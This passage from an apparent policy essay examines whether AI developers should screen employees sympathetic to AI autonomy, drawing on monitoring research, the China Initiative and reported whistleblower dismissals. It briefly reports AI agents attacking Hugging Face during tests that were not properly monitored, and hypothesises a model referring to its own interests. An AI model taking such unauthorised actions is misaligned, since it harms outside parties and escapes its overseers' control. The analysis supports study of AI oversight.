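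The overall result for performance was close to zero, although *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) found an improvement among 223 employees in China. This disagreement matters little to a developer, which logs downloads to catch thieves, not to make engineers work faster. Stress is more relevant, and its correlation with monitoring was 0.16 in real workplaces and zero in laboratories. Job satisfaction suffered most when monitoring included performance targets (−0.25) or feedback to staff (−0.31), which security logs normally lack.

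Conduct-based controls cause these harms too. The SL5 draft would have developers monitor the custodians of the weights intensively, whatever they believed. Ravid, White and colleagues found in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* that workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them more openly and less invasively. A developer could more easily tell everyone in a role that it logs their downloads than tell one engineer that it reads her logs more closely because of her blog. But no known study has compared monitoring a whole team with singling out one member for an opinion, so the size of the extra harm is a guess.

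### Support from the employer

CERT, the Carnegie Mellon programme that studied saboteurs, has also studied whether treating staff well prevents insider harm. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) argued for measures that encourage staff to act in the organisation's interests instead of forcing them to. Much of this work concerns perceived organisational support, which is how far employees believe their employer values their work and cares about their wellbeing. *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence* describes practices that build this belief and complement rules, monitoring and technical limits.

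The theory fits the earlier finding that most saboteurs had a grievance about work, but the direct evidence for it is weak. *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction* draws on three insider incidents and an exploratory survey of organisations. Three incidents can't show how often well-supported staff betray their employers. Organisations that treat their staff well may also have better access controls, which could themselves reduce insider incidents.

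If the theory is right, belief-based screening is counterproductive, because the company is telling some of its staff that it trusts them less. *Balancing Organizational Incentives to Counter Insider Threat* (2018) suggests that an insider-threat programme can become an advocate for the workforce, which would reassure employees who feel threatened by a search for wrongdoers. Engineers who have begun to think of a model as a person might ask such a programme for help, but few would if it kept a list of people with that opinion.

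### The China Initiative

In 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative to combat the theft of American technology and trade secrets for China. The department brought more than 20 cases against scientists of Chinese descent, and most ended in not guilty verdicts or hung juries, according to Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*. The department ended the initiative in early 2022, citing perceptions that it "unfairly painted" Chinese Americans and US residents of Chinese origin as disloyal.

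In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), Xie, Lin and colleagues studied how scientists reacted. They surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities, according to the abstract of the 2023 version. *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023) reports that 72% of respondents felt unsafe, over a third felt unwelcome, and 86% found it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier.

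A brief from Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, adds that 61% were considering leaving the country and 45% were avoiding applications for federal grants. The second figure may be more useful to an AI developer, because these scientists had kept their jobs but were avoiding work that might attract an investigator. An engineer who feared questions about her views could similarly avoid applying for a post with access to model weights or on a safety team, and the company would not know it had lost a candidate.

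Xie and colleagues also tracked departures using the institutions that scientists listed on more than 2.3 million papers. Departures of China-born scientists rose by 75% after the initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left moved to China. Most China-born scientists still intended to stay in the United States. Some of the rise may have had other causes, such as better jobs in China or the pandemic. The survey is also limited, because frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer it, and it was done only once, so it can't show how the same people felt before 2018.

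The analogy fails in several ways. Ancestry is no evidence of what a person intends to do, whereas a belief that AI should be free might be. The government could also send a scientist to prison, while an employer can only take away a job or an assignment. These differences suggest that fear would be milder among AI staff. But people can hide an opinion, so more of the harm might come from silence and less from departures. The group is also harder to define. A scientist knows whether her family came from China, but an engineer may not know whether an essay on model welfare makes her a sympathiser, so suspicion could frighten people the company never meant to include. The 72% and 61% figures are therefore not reliable estimates for an AI company.

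### Hiring, and where rejected staff go

Applicants may also avoid a company that seems suspicious of its staff. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* cites a 2017 study by Holt, Lang and Sutton, which suggested that people may be less willing to accept a job at a firm that monitors staff heavily and tend to see such a firm as less ethical. The usual justifications for the monitoring did not improve their view of the firm's ethics. The effect could be smaller for leading AI developers, because they pay very well and offer unusual work. The podcast host Rob Wiblin believes AI companies already fear losing talent if their staff conclude that the companies are "the bad guys", but he gives no figures.

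An engineer whom one developer turns away can work for another. If the competitor gives that person the same access to an equally dangerous model, the public faces the same risk, or a greater one if the competitor has weaker controls. Screening reduces the danger to the public only if excluded people end up in less sensitive work, or if every developer with a dangerous model applies similar rules. A company that screens because it fears a catastrophe should therefore consider where the people it excludes will work, though one that cares mainly about its own liability might not.

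### Warnings that staff keep to themselves

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times report, gives two employees' account of warning OpenAI's top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The employees said they emailed the executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They said executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and that the company added no security measures. The reporters saw some of the messages. OpenAI's spokesman said the company takes concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

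OpenAI staff had complained about security since before the company launched ChatGPT in 2022, and some had gone to the board, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Three people told Reuters that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, which are closed environments where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified the tools without checking the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now conducts regular reviews.

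By these accounts, executives ignored the warnings because they were in a hurry, not because they distrusted anyone's beliefs about AI. The episode shows how valuable a warning can be, since better monitoring might have caught the agents earlier, but it isn't evidence that labelling people silences them. A manager under pressure to release a model would also find it easier to ignore an email from a known sympathiser, particularly if it reported that a model had begun to refer to its own interests, and an employee who expected that response might not write the email.

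Another invented example shows how lost warnings could cancel the benefit of screening. Suppose that five sympathisers work in the weights group and that each poses the risk assumed in the case for screening, three in 100,000 a year against one in 100,000 for a colleague. Replacing all five lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by one in 10,000. Now suppose that warnings from staff have a one in 1,000 chance each year of preventing an equally bad disaster, and that the screening policy silences a tenth of those warnings. This raises the yearly chance of a disaster by one in 10,000, which cancels the reduction. Because the two disasters are equally bad, their size doesn't affect the comparison, so a developer can't settle the matter by pointing to how much is at stake.

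Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI who now heads the Center for AI Safety, claims that xAI dismissed him for raising safety concerns. He sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court in June 2026. According to NDTV, he alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, disregarded Musk's wish for safety testing and rejected the safety measures that Kim wanted. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) dates the dismissal to September 2025, before a planned presentation on safety to the company's leaders. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

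Kim wanted more control over AI, so his case doesn't involve sympathy for AI autonomy. But Michael Druggan says xAI dismissed him in the same year for his views on AI succession. If both accounts are accurate, an xAI employee could lose a job for welcoming a dangerous AI or for trying to make one safer. Colleagues who heard both stories might decide to say nothing about AI.

Rules about conduct can have a similar effect when staff don't know what would break them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after it investigated a leak about the design of its models. Security officers asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of the researchers had sent disappearing messages to an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three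 deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say that OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denies that it has dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He has a grievance and is reporting what others told him, so this is weak evidence of a general fear. Still, fear is a plausible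 reaction from people who saw the company dismiss three colleagues and don't know why.

### Who would judge

Someone would have to decide which opinions count as sympathy and which employees hold them. According to accounts of his quarrel with Elon Musk, Larry Page regarded a preference for humans as a prejudice. A founder with that view could reverse the test, trusting successionists and keeping engineers who put humans first away from sensitive work. No one appears to have established how many executives at today's AI developers hold such views, and ordinary employees can't screen them.

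Executives with no interest in succession may have another reason to misjudge critics. OpenAI employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the head of information security, make many everyday security decisions. A senior executive who wants a model released on time has a motive to see a critic as disloyal. Security staff can also take criticism personally. In July, after outside researchers at the firm Hacktron showed they could break into OpenAI's systems, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500.

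The same person can be both a source of warnings and a suspected insider. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo arguing that China could infiltrate the company, and he shared it with some board members. By January 2024 OpenAI was advertising for an "insider risk investigator", and that April it dismissed Aschenbrenner and a colleague over alleged leaks, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. These accounts don't show that the memo led to the dismissal, and a person can be right about poor security and still break a confidentiality rule. But when managers decide whether an employee who criticised them is a risk, outsiders have little reason to trust the decision.

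A test for sympathisers could also catch staff who want AI development to slow down, since a question about whether employees support the company's plans for AI would flag both groups. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow development before OpenAI dismissed her, though no public evidence links the letter to the dismissal. Many people who want a slowdown want humans to have more control over AI, so a developer that used the test to remove them would lose some of the staff most likely to report a dangerous model.

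### Narrow rules, written criteria and appeal

Supporters of screening can reply that most of these harms come from vague rules and careless managers. No author appears to have made this reply for AI developers, so its details are a reconstruction. A developer could screen only the few posts with access to the weights or control over safeguards. In the hypothetical company of 5,000 people, that would directly affect about five sympathisers instead of 500. Other staff could argue for AI rights at work, and the only risk to them would be losing a future transfer into one of the screened posts.

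The company could also publish its criteria. It might list praise for stealing model weights, or refusal to carry out a proper shutdown order, as signs of risk. It would state that attending a symposium, studying model welfare and criticising the company are not. The American clearance guidelines similarly distinguish between lawful and unlawful activity. With published criteria, an engineer could check her own essay against the rule, and a manager who wanted to punish a critic would need to identify a listed behaviour.

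An employee who lost access would receive the reasons in writing and could appeal to people who do not report to the executives in charge of releases. The company could suspend access during the appeal but keep paying the person. The evidence on monitoring gives this proposal some support, because monitoring had a weaker effect on rule-breaking among people who felt that their employer treated them fairly. A reviewer who saw the confidential evidence could also confirm that it existed without publishing it, so remaining staff in a dispute like the one at OpenAI would not have to rely on two conflicting accounts.

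These changes could reverse the result of the invented example. If a narrow rule silenced one warning in 100 instead of one in ten, it would raise the yearly chance of a disaster by one in 100,000, while replacing the five sympathisers would still lower it by one in 10,000, so screening would be worthwhile. But if dual authorisation and similar controls already stopped 99% of attempts, replacing the sympathisers would lower the chance by only one in a million, and even the narrow rule would do more harm than good. The reply is therefore strongest for a developer with weak access controls, and that developer could probably gain more by improving the controls than by screening.

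Appeals also help only people who use them. Hundreds of federal employees under investigation in Truman's loyalty programme resigned before a hearing, some perhaps to avoid the ordeal. J. Robert Oppenheimer had a hearing, but the government took 68 years to concede that the process had been unfair. A good appeal procedure would be quicker, but in a small field, colleagues and future employers may remember the accusation longer than the result.

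Some costs would remain even with careful rules. An engineer who hoped to join the weights group would have a reason to keep quiet years in advance. Some qualified people would never apply, and the company could lose part of what welfare researchers learn about its models. Reviewers would still misjudge people whose views were unclear, and sympathisers who lied would keep their access.

No AI developer appears to have published figures on how many employees withheld a concern, avoided a sensitive post or resigned because they feared how others would judge their views on AI. It is also unknown how many useful warnings come from sympathetic staff, or whether an appeal procedure would make them more willing to raise concerns. A company that introduced screening today would have no baseline for measuring its effects.
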